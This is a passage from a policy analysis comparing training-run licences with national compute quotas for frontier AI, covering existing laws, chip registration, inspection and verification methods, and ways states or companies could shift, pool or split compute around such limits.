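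These limits are very low by current standards. About 80 H100s could reach the upper one in a year, and a single H100 could reach the lower one in a month. The treaty would also prohibit possession and use of systems above the limit, including GPT-4, which was already on the market when Miotti published the draft. However, the definition of FLOP counts only 32-bit operations, so on a literal reading a very large run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic might stay under the limit.

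Under a prohibition, the regulator only has to establish how many operations a run used, and does not have to judge whether a run above the line is safe. But governments would have to decide whether the prohibition applied to everyone, and Miotti's papers differ on this. The treaty text contains no exemption, while *Taking control* proposes one for MAGIC, a multinational laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train models above the line.

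Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the laboratory could take its time because it would have no competitors. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, move to more capable ones only after proving the earlier ones safe, and stop if it could not. Member states would share the benefits, which would give them a reason to accept the prohibition elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could slow it down, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of one.

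The argument against exempting an international laboratory from the cap is that nobody, including the laboratory, knows how to control a superintelligent system. Security good enough to stop thieves might not contain it. The exemption also makes it difficult to choose a threshold. If the threshold is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it in their own projects. If it is so high that exceeding it might be disastrous, the laboratory shouldn't exceed it either.

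MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest. *Taking control* gives it the job of setting the threshold and certifying national regulators, so the only organisation with a licence would decide who else could have one. Separating the regulator from the laboratory would remove that conflict but wouldn't settle the disagreement about danger, which depends on whether researchers can learn to control powerful systems by studying weaker ones. If they can, the laboratory doesn't need an exemption yet. If they need to study the powerful systems directly, a prohibition without exceptions could last indefinitely. The treaty would let a future agency research "highly powerful" systems and lift the moratorium if there is compelling evidence of safety, but it doesn't specify whether that research could exceed the compute limit.

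### What existing laws require

None of the main European and American laws on advanced AI requires permission to start a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It doesn't need approval before release, but the Commission can demand that it restrict or withdraw a model.

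President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe planned as well as current training, so the government could have learned of a run before it began, but the order gave it no power to refuse one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

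California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above this level need no permission at any stage, but they must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

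Under the US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The decision is based on a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations, rather than on a compute threshold. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.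 The voluntary system may also have more influence than the order's text suggests. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks the government had used it to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

Several proposals in Congress go further, mostly by restricting release. Senate bill S. 2938, whose text is on congress.wiki, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a decision in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

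In the House, the draft *Great American AI Act* (2026) would license the auditors who examine frontier developers, rather than training runs. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes audits twice a year. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

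Only one of these proposals, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, clearly restricts training. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal body had rules and a process for reviewing models. Press accounts differ on what would follow the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes federal approval before deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes credentials that would allow laboratories to work on advanced AI, which sounds more like a developer licence. The bill could contain both requirements.

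| Measure | Status | Is permission needed? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No, notification | During training or soon after |
| US order of 2023 | Revoked in 2025 | No, reporting | Before and during training |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, publication and reporting | Mainly at release |
| US order of June 2026 | In force | No, voluntary access | Before release |
| S. 2938 | Bill | No, but evaluation is compulsory | Before release |
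| Senate negotiators' draft | Stalled in September 2026 | Not by default, but the government could block | Before release |
| Great American AI Act | House draft | Only for auditors | Twice-yearly audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Yes, after an initial pause | Before release, and possibly before training |

An international licence for training runs would therefore go well beyond the domestic law of the countries that would have to apply it. Negotiators could borrow thresholds and ways of counting operations from these laws, but they would have to create a procedure for refusing a licence.

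### Judging a model before it exists

The main difficulty with that procedure is that the regulator has no model to test. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and Hausenloy and colleagues note that some abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used it. Aguirre's tiers have the same problem, because a developer needs approval only if its model will be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the regulator must decide this before training.

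The objection is most damaging to rules that demand proof of safety. Miotti admits in *Taking control* that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". A regulator who applied Miotti's standard honestly would therefore refuse every application, and the licence would amount to a ban at the lower threshold. Someone who wants to stop the development of more powerful AI might be content with that, but governments should know that they are agreeing to a ban.

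One reply is that developers can forecast a model's abilities from smaller ones. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 partly supports this. The company used runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast accurately how well it would predict text. It also forecast the results on a set of programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. A regulator cares about abilities such as helping to design a pathogen, and a good forecast of average error in predicting text doesn't establish whether a model will have them. Forecasts are also less useful when a developer changes its method, for example by using much more reinforcement learning. Still, they are probably good enough to distinguish a run that slightly enlarges a familiar model from one that goes far beyond it.

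The other reply is to approve the run in stages. The regulator permits some training, tests a checkpoint and then decides whether to allow the next stage. In the earlier example of a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s, ten equal stages would take about six days each. If each test takes two weeks and training stops during the tests, the nine pauses add 126 days to the 58-day run. If training continues during the tests, inspectors get their first result around day 20, when about a third of the run is over. On 700,000 H100s, the whole run would take just over eight days and finish before the first test did. Staged approval therefore requires either much faster tests or developers who accept long delays.

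A checkpoint can also mislead inspectors, because post-training brings out many of a model's useful skills. Inspectors who tested a model halfway through the first large run could miss what it would be able to do a month later. They could post-train a copy themselves, which would take some compute, or put more of the stages into post-training. A licence that covered only the first run would leave post-training unchecked.

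Aguirre's most demanding tier suggests a more workable approach, in which the regulator approves a safety and security plan before training and judges the model itself only before release. Inspectors can check much of the plan without knowing exactly what the model will do. They can try to break into the data centre's network, find out who has access to the parameters and test the off-switch. They still need a forecast of the model's capabilities to decide how strict the precautions should be, but a rough one is enough if they prepare for a model somewhat more capable than they expect.

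The objection does not rule out this kind of licence if each new model is a fairly small step beyond those already tested and inspectors can stop the run. However, most applications from careful developers would be approved. Governments that wanted fewer large runs, as well as safer ones, would need a ceiling or a limit on the number of licences.

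## Checking a national total and checking a single run

The simplest argument for a quota over a licence is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are doing. This is probably true of chips a country has declared. But the argument also assumes that a quota requires only a count, and that inspectors can find all the chips the quota covers.

### Three jobs for inspectors

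Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of declared chips, making sure new chips are registered, and finding hidden capacity. How much of each task a treaty requires depends on what the treaty limits.

| Rule | Declared chips | New chips | Hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on chips held | Check that they are where the country says they are | Register all of them | Find enough of it to trust the total |
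| Quota on operations per year | Also meter how much work they do | Register all of them | Find enough of it to trust the total |
| Run licence | Also check what work they do | Register enough to prevent secret large clusters | Find every site that could finish a run above the threshold |

A quota on the chips a country holds comes closest to being checkable by counting alone. Inspectors need to know only whether a rack of chips is still there and whether anyone has brought in more, not whether it is training a model or doing work for a bank. A quota on operations loses much of this advantage, because the same chips could sit idle all year or run at full capacity. If the quota covered only AI development, auditors would also have to check how companies divide their compute between AI development and other uses.

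Run licences require all three tasks, but inspectors can ignore the smallest sites. Under a quota, they have to count the small sites too, or accept an error in the total. Ten unregistered sites with 1,000 H100s each would put a country with a quota of 50,000 chips over its limit by 20%. But none of these sites could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than about eight years unless its owners linked it to others.

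### Registering chips

Either design would start with a registry. Owners would report which chips they have and where, and update the record whenever they sold or moved any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments with enough political will could set up a registry, chip counts and data-centre inspections in less than a year. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the registry. They would also monitor the exits and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed between visits.

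Inspectors can check the count with fairly little work by sampling. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips at a site but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

New chips are the easiest to register, because fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to work however low a treaty sets its threshold. A factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, though secret factories could eventually undermine the tracking.

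Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Named companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count, but far fewer have a known location. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. But it looked only for large sites and had no legal powers. A government could order companies to disclose where their chips are, so inspectors should be able to locate many more.

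Smuggling makes any registry less reliable. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American export controls give officials no way to check who uses a chip after the sale or to detect its diversion through a third country. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the compute in China, by Epoch AI's estimate, and export records would assign them to whichever country the first buyer named. A quota based on these records would therefore miss a large part of China's compute and overstate that of other countries. Under licensing, the smuggled chips could be used for runs that no regulator had approved.

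Inspectors could make smuggling harder by requiring owners to produce any registered chip on request, or to prove that they had scrapped it. Chips could also report their own location by answering timed signals from servers around the world. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, because the signal had no time to travel far. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this location system would take two to four years to introduce. Its main weakness is that each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

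### Finding hidden chips

Registration doesn't help with chips that went missing before it began. Large data centres are visible from space mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of this size and above, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary:

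| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Size of run it could finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 10^27 operations |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the size of building | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10^24 |

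The last column again assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform 1.26 × 10^26 operations a year. A site of that size, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could therefore complete a run at California's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. At 10^25 operations, where ControlAI would require a licence, the same site would need 29 days, and a site with 1,000 H100s would need 290.

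Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. That is probably too low, but inspectors could still visit about that many sites. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s. A treaty that covered clusters of more than 16 H100s would therefore have to rely mostly on registration and informants.

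A state that deliberately concealed a site could do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Public sources don't identify the corporate owners of 4.5 million chips. If investigators could trace most of these, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, which Koopmanschap and Barten offer as a rough upper limit. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s in one cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three days.

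These numbers are uncertain. The 10 MW figure rests on a single public analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and describe their estimates for concealed sites as highly uncertain. They consider only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles that might stop inspectors sooner.

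People may be better than satellites at revealing a hidden project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Any of them could report a violation. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants' families, and rewards modelled on those of the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a secret project might employ far fewer people and choose them more carefully, and Baker and colleagues expect it to need fewer still as AI takes over more of the research.

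Hidden chips affect the two designs differently. If the United States hid 10,000 H100s, it would exceed a quota of 14.4 million by 0.07%, which inspectors would neither notice nor consider important. Under licensing, the same chips could carry out a prohibited run every ten months. The quota is less affected by hidden chips only because it doesn't prohibit that run. If the agreement is meant to prevent dangerous models, the hidden chips are just as dangerous under either design.

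### How inspectors would check one run

Declared chips are much harder to check under licensing than under a quota. Baker and colleagues split the job into four questions: whether the developer carried out the run it described, whether that run followed the rules, whether the same data centre did any other large job, and whether the developer has another data centre that it hasn't declared. A developer who wants to cheat will do so in whichever way is hardest to detect, so excellent monitoring of a declared site is of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones.

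Much of the technical work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes software built into each chip. At random times during training, the software would occasionally take a snapshot of the chip's memory, which holds part of the model's parameters. The chip would then compute a hash of the snapshot, a short code that identifies it, and store the hash where the developer couldn't alter it. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data, the settings and the checkpoints.

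Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains them. A computer that both sides trust would rerun short segments of the transcript and check whether the results roughly match. If they matched, the inspectors could work out how many operations the run used and what data went into it, then compare this with the licence. The developer wouldn't have to show the inspectors the model, because the trusted computer could report only whether the run complied.

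Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and somebody completes an illegal run of about 10^25 operations in a month. At full speed this takes around 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the total. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips involved will have saved at least one that month. The chance that a chip picked at random holds evidence is

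0.00013 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00012.

For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors would have to check

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00012) ≈ 19,000 chips a month.

This comes to about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000, the job needs 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021 to inspect nuclear sites. With the same stock of chips, a threshold of 10^26 would require about 23 inspectors, and a threshold of 10^24 about 2,300.

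Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach about twice the permitted size, because a snapshot proves nothing if the chip took it before the run passed the threshold. Manufacturers would first have to develop the logging software and install it on every chip. Shavit would also exempt some chips from logging at first, because they do other work, such as climate modelling, that inspectors can't easily distinguish from training.

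Inspectors who rerun a training run must allow some margin for error, because two runs with identical settings don't give exactly the same results. A developer might exploit that margin to pass off a false transcript. Researchers have designed tests against this, but Baker and colleagues still list it as an open problem. Rerunning would also require the two sides to build a computer that neither could tamper with or use to steal the other's secrets.

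### Watching the chips from outside

Because a state may control the chips it has to declare, several methods rely on separate devices. Network taps would record the data that chips send one another, and inspectors would compare the recordings with the traffic they expect from the declared run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for such a device, which would supply evidence about declared clusters but not hidden ones. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough taps, which would capture all traffic between individual chips, would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chip.

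The most encouraging recent result comes from power measurements. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one (inference). They hid 188 episodes of training among periods of declared inference. A monitor that analysed the current detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It needed a recording of the declared work but no examples of prohibited work.

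The result is a long way from a working inspection system. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean over 11,000 alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. However, a single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips. The method also fails without warning if the operator trains a model during the initial recording, because the monitor then treats training as normal. Inspectors would therefore have to be present for that recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar, in which inspectors read the code while they record its power use, and afterwards monitor only the power.

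A simpler precaution is to make large runs physically difficult. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still run models that answer customers' questions in text, but it would be hard to use them together for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this within a year, without reading any code. The slow connections might interfere with legitimate work on images and video, and developers may find ways to train large models despite them.

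The chips' own security features could in principle provide the most detailed evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test a model confidentially. These features would be much harder to protect against a hostile state with physical access to the chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's equivalent technologies in 2024, and manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

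### Metering a year's operations

Checking a quota on operations doesn't require knowing what each job is for, but someone still has to add up the operations of every chip. H100s already contain counters that track operations. According to Ansari, engineers designed these for debugging, and an operator could probably interfere with them. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would have to estimate operations from power use and the operators' own records.

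The treaty would also have to define which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that needs 10^25 operations without the repeats may involve 1.5 × 10^25 with them. If inspectors ignored the difference, an operator could use it to hide other work.

Still, an approximate meter may be good enough for a quota when it would be useless for a licence. Suppose inspectors can measure the total operations of 14.4 million H100s to within 5%. For a national quota, an error of 5% is probably tolerable. But 5% of a year's operations is

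0.05 × 14.4 million × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 9 × 10^27,

enough for 90 unlicensed runs of 10^26. To enforce licences, inspectors need to know what the chips were doing as well as how much they did.

### What works today

Scher and Thiergart published their estimates of readiness in November 2024. Together with Ansari's from April 2026, they give roughly this picture:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
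|---|---|---|
| Registry, serial numbers and cameras | Where declared chips are | Less than a year |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | In use for other purposes |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a large run would be difficult | Less than a year |
| Power use compared with an approved recording | That the work has changed | Less than two years |
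| Timed location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Two to four years |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | That a run happened as described | One to five years |
| Secure devices attached to chips | What a chip is doing | Two to five years |
| Secure counters inside chips | How many operations a chip performed | Up to eight years, including deployment |

Most of the methods needed for a quota on chips are near the top, while most of those needed for a licence or a quota on operations are near the bottom. Ansari rated twenty hardware methods and similarly found that the ones most useful for verifying treaties are the least mature. Software has identified AI training from cloud companies' data with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Experts disagree widely about how soon hardware could verify agreements between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's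 *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Governments might not have to wait for better hardware if they gave inspectors more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would question employees, visit data centres and have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of what the chips are running. Companies already collect most of this information for their own use. Inspectors could also compare each company's declared chips with manufacturers' production and sales records. Resident inspection has a precedent in American nuclear power plants, where the national regulator has stationed inspectors since 1978.

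This would make licences enforceable much sooner, and it is probably the best reply to the claim that only quotas are practical. But each country would learn the other's most valuable technical secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of them. That may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that is trying to improve its companies' security. Counting chips requires much less disclosure, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were.

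When inspectors can't establish what a site is doing, they can insist that the operator switch it off, and they can easily check this from the site's power use. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes control of declared chips feasible even if the other methods fail. A shutdown would disrupt hospitals and banks if the site also serves them.

### Who polices whom

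Under a quota, each government reports its own chip total. If it has 2.5 million chips and declares 2 million, the whole country benefits from the false figure, so officials have little reason to correct it. Other governments can compare the figure with manufacturers' sales records. This check works well for a country that imports its chips but badly for one that makes its own, which is a particular problem with China.

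Under licensing, a government mainly polices companies. It can search their offices and prosecute their managers, and it has its own reasons to stop them from acting recklessly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies confirm the notice before they provide the chips. That would work for developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google owns its chips and would be checking its own notice.

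Domestic regulators have little experience with this kind of checking. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States under its 2023 order and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to verify them. The UN board's brief states that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

A government may also be far more lenient with its own laboratories. Suppose the United States exempted 5% of its chips from licensing for military work. Those chips, equivalent to 720,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in four days, and other countries would have no right to ask about it. A quota on chips held has an advantage here, because the military's chips would still count towards the total, and inspectors could count them without learning what they were for, as long as the military let them in.

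If a company breaks the rules, other countries will want to know whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, which they should notice before foreign inspectors do. A government that failed to report one would look complicit. But this helps only once somebody else has discovered the violation. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

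Scher argues that search warrants would have to be international so that governments couldn't go easy on themselves. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever used this power. A hidden data centre leaves nothing like the traces in the air that exposed violations of the ozone treaty, so tips would probably come from national intelligence agencies, as they often have for the IAEA. Countries without strong intelligence services would then depend on the United States and China to watch each other.

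## Moving, pooling and splitting compute

Even if inspectors could see every chip, companies and governments could obey the text of an agreement and still defeat its purpose. A quota limits each country separately, so companies have a reason to combine chips from several countries. A run licence applies only above a threshold and only in countries that require one, so developers gain if they can build the same model from smaller runs or train it elsewhere.

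### One rental under three accounting rules

Suppose country A is allowed to hold 600,000 H100-equivalents, B 300,000 and C 100,000. All three are at their limits, and the largest possible project would use all of A's chips. A company in A then rents every chip in C.

If the treaty counts chips by location, each country still has its permitted number and the world total is still a million. But the largest project can now use 700,000 chips instead of 600,000, which would shorten a run the size of Grok 4's from about 24 days to 21.

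If the treaty counts chips by user, the rental puts A 100,000 chips over its quota. The company would have to give up the rental, or A would have to free the same number of chips at home, perhaps by renting them to users in C. Counting by owner gives the same result only if the company in A owns the chips in C, or if the treaty treats a long lease as ownership.

| Accounting rule | A | B | C | Is A within its quota? |
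|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Owner, if a company in C owns the rented chips | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Owner, if the company in A owns them or a lease counts as ownership | 700,000 | 300,000 | 0 | No |
| User | 700,000 | 300,000 | 0 | No |

The company could benefit from the rental without training across a border. Say it controls all of A's chips and uses 400,000 for training and 200,000 to answer customers. If it moves half the work of answering customers to C, it can train on 500,000 chips at home, 25% more than before. Customers would probably notice only slightly slower replies.

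Location is the easiest for inspectors to check, since they only have to find the chip, but it is the weakest basis for a quota when developers can rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Ownership is fairly easy to look up in company records, but it is almost as easy to change, since the company in A could sell its chips to a firm in C and lease them back.

Counting compute by user best fits the purpose of a safety agreement, but inspectors would need cloud companies' customer records, and a customer may be a reseller or a front for someone else. The treaty would also have to define a user. When a French hospital sends a question to an American model running in Finland, the user could be the hospital or the American developer. The developer is the better choice for limiting dangerous AI, because it decides whether the chips serve hospitals or train the next model.

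Negotiators could avoid some of this by also limiting how many chips any one developer may use, wherever the chips are. With a limit of 300,000, the company would gain nothing from the rental in C. But inspectors would then have to track individual projects as well as national totals, and much of a quota's appeal was that they could track only the totals.

### Trading and hoarding

C could also sell its allowance, which would let the company install another 100,000 chips in A. The largest project would again grow to 700,000 chips, this time in one country and perhaps on one site.

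There is a decent case for allowing such sales. They would bring money to countries that have allowances but little use for chips, and they would let companies build where electricity is cheap. They could also make an allocation by population less of a shock. If the world froze its stock of chips at 20 million H100-equivalents and divided it by population, the United States would have 14.4 million chips but an allowance for only 0.8 million. Other countries together would have about 13.5 million spare allowances, which American companies could buy for a lot of money to keep practically every chip.

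Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that gave industrialised countries tradable limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. Negotiators based the limits on emissions in 1990, just before the collapse of Soviet industry. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990, but their emissions had already fallen far below that level, so they had a huge surplus to sell or save.

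Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, added up the results for the 36 countries that took part fully. Nine emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with allowances or credits from abroad, so all 36 complied. Over the five-year period, the 36 together emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than the treaty permitted. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of that annual gap to surplus that existed regardless of climate policy, which critics called "hot air". Perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence that a set of quotas has restrained anyone.

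A compute treaty would probably not create surplus quotas in the same way. The former Soviet Union had a surplus because its emissions had fallen since the base year. The world's stock of AI compute is growing fast, so quotas based on past holdings would be tight from the first day. A surplus would instead come from dividing the total by population or equally among countries, or from a generous forecast of growth.

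Trade in compute is also riskier than the comparison with carbon trading suggests. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever someone emits it, so it doesn't matter who buys an allowance as long as total emissions stay within the limit. The same is true of the ozone treaty, which also lets its members transfer allowances. But 100,000 chips added to the world's largest AI project could be much more dangerous than the same chips spread over a hundred universities. Negotiators might therefore allow sales only to countries or developers below a certain size.

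A rich country could buy and hoard allowances to keep them from a rival. Under a quota on operations per year, a country might also save its unused allowance, as Kyoto's members could. If it had 10^27 operations a year and saved three years' worth, it could perform 4 × 10^27 in the fourth year, provided it had enough chips. Allowances that expire at the end of each year would prevent this saving.

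Run licences are harder to trade or hoard than quotas because each one covers a particular run by a particular developer. If a regulator issued only a few each year, companies might apply for runs they had no immediate plan to start, but a licence with a start date would lapse if the run hadn't begun by then. A developer licence would be easier to acquire, since a company could buy another company that has one.

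### Joint projects

Governments could also pool their shares openly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project for "AI bridge powers". These are countries with good researchers and some compute, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on their own. The blueprint's main argument is that countries can share the cost of training a model because that cost, unlike the cost of running it, doesn't rise with the number of users in each country. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

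In October 2025, known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These counts are far below estimates of the whole stock, but they are good enough to show the effect of pooling. If the six countries put all their known compute into one project, they could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, while a single country with a sixth of that compute would need three years. The European Union also plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If the chips at all five sites matched H100s and worked together without loss, they could complete the same run in 29 days.

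Abecassis and colleagues wrote the blueprint to help its members reach the frontier and don't discuss quotas. A quota would strengthen their case, though, because a country that may not buy more chips can enlarge its project only by joining with others or renting their compute. Abecassis and colleagues advise against relying on rented foreign compute, since the provider could read the data, tamper with the model or cut off access.

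Whether such a bloc makes the world safer depends on what its members would otherwise have done. Suppose B and C pool their 400,000 chips. If each had been about to train powerful models of its own, pooling helps, because it leaves two such projects instead of three and lets officials from both countries see inside the joint one. If neither would have tried alone, pooling gives A's company a new competitor and a reason to hurry. The blueprint looks more like the harmful case, because it argues that no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme by itself. If A joined too, the largest project would grow by two thirds, to a million chips, but it would have no rival. This is close to the idea behind MAGIC, and its safety would depend almost entirely on the supervision.

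Joint ownership doesn't guarantee good supervision. Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a technology from others, and they count this as a benefit, but that difficulty would be a serious weakness in a project that might produce something too dangerous to share. A treaty could reasonably allow pooling only if the members closed their separate frontier projects and admitted inspectors from outside the bloc.

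### Training one model at distant sites

A bloc or a renter gains more if distant data centres can train one model together. Epoch AI argues in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that they can, and that companies could form a single cluster for frontier training by linking sites near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers had already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre.

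Splitting a training run between distant sites is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data. In the standard method, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After every step, the groups exchange their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Chips inside a data centre can exchange data at tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second, while a home internet connection might upload 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

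The DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) method reduces the traffic by letting each site train on its own for many steps before exchanging data. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites need a five-hundredth of the bandwidth, and the model is only slightly worse. Developers can also compress the corrections or send only the largest ones. Model quality falls as the number of sites grows. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates from this that 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as one site. That estimate is uncertain because the experiments covered at most eight sites.

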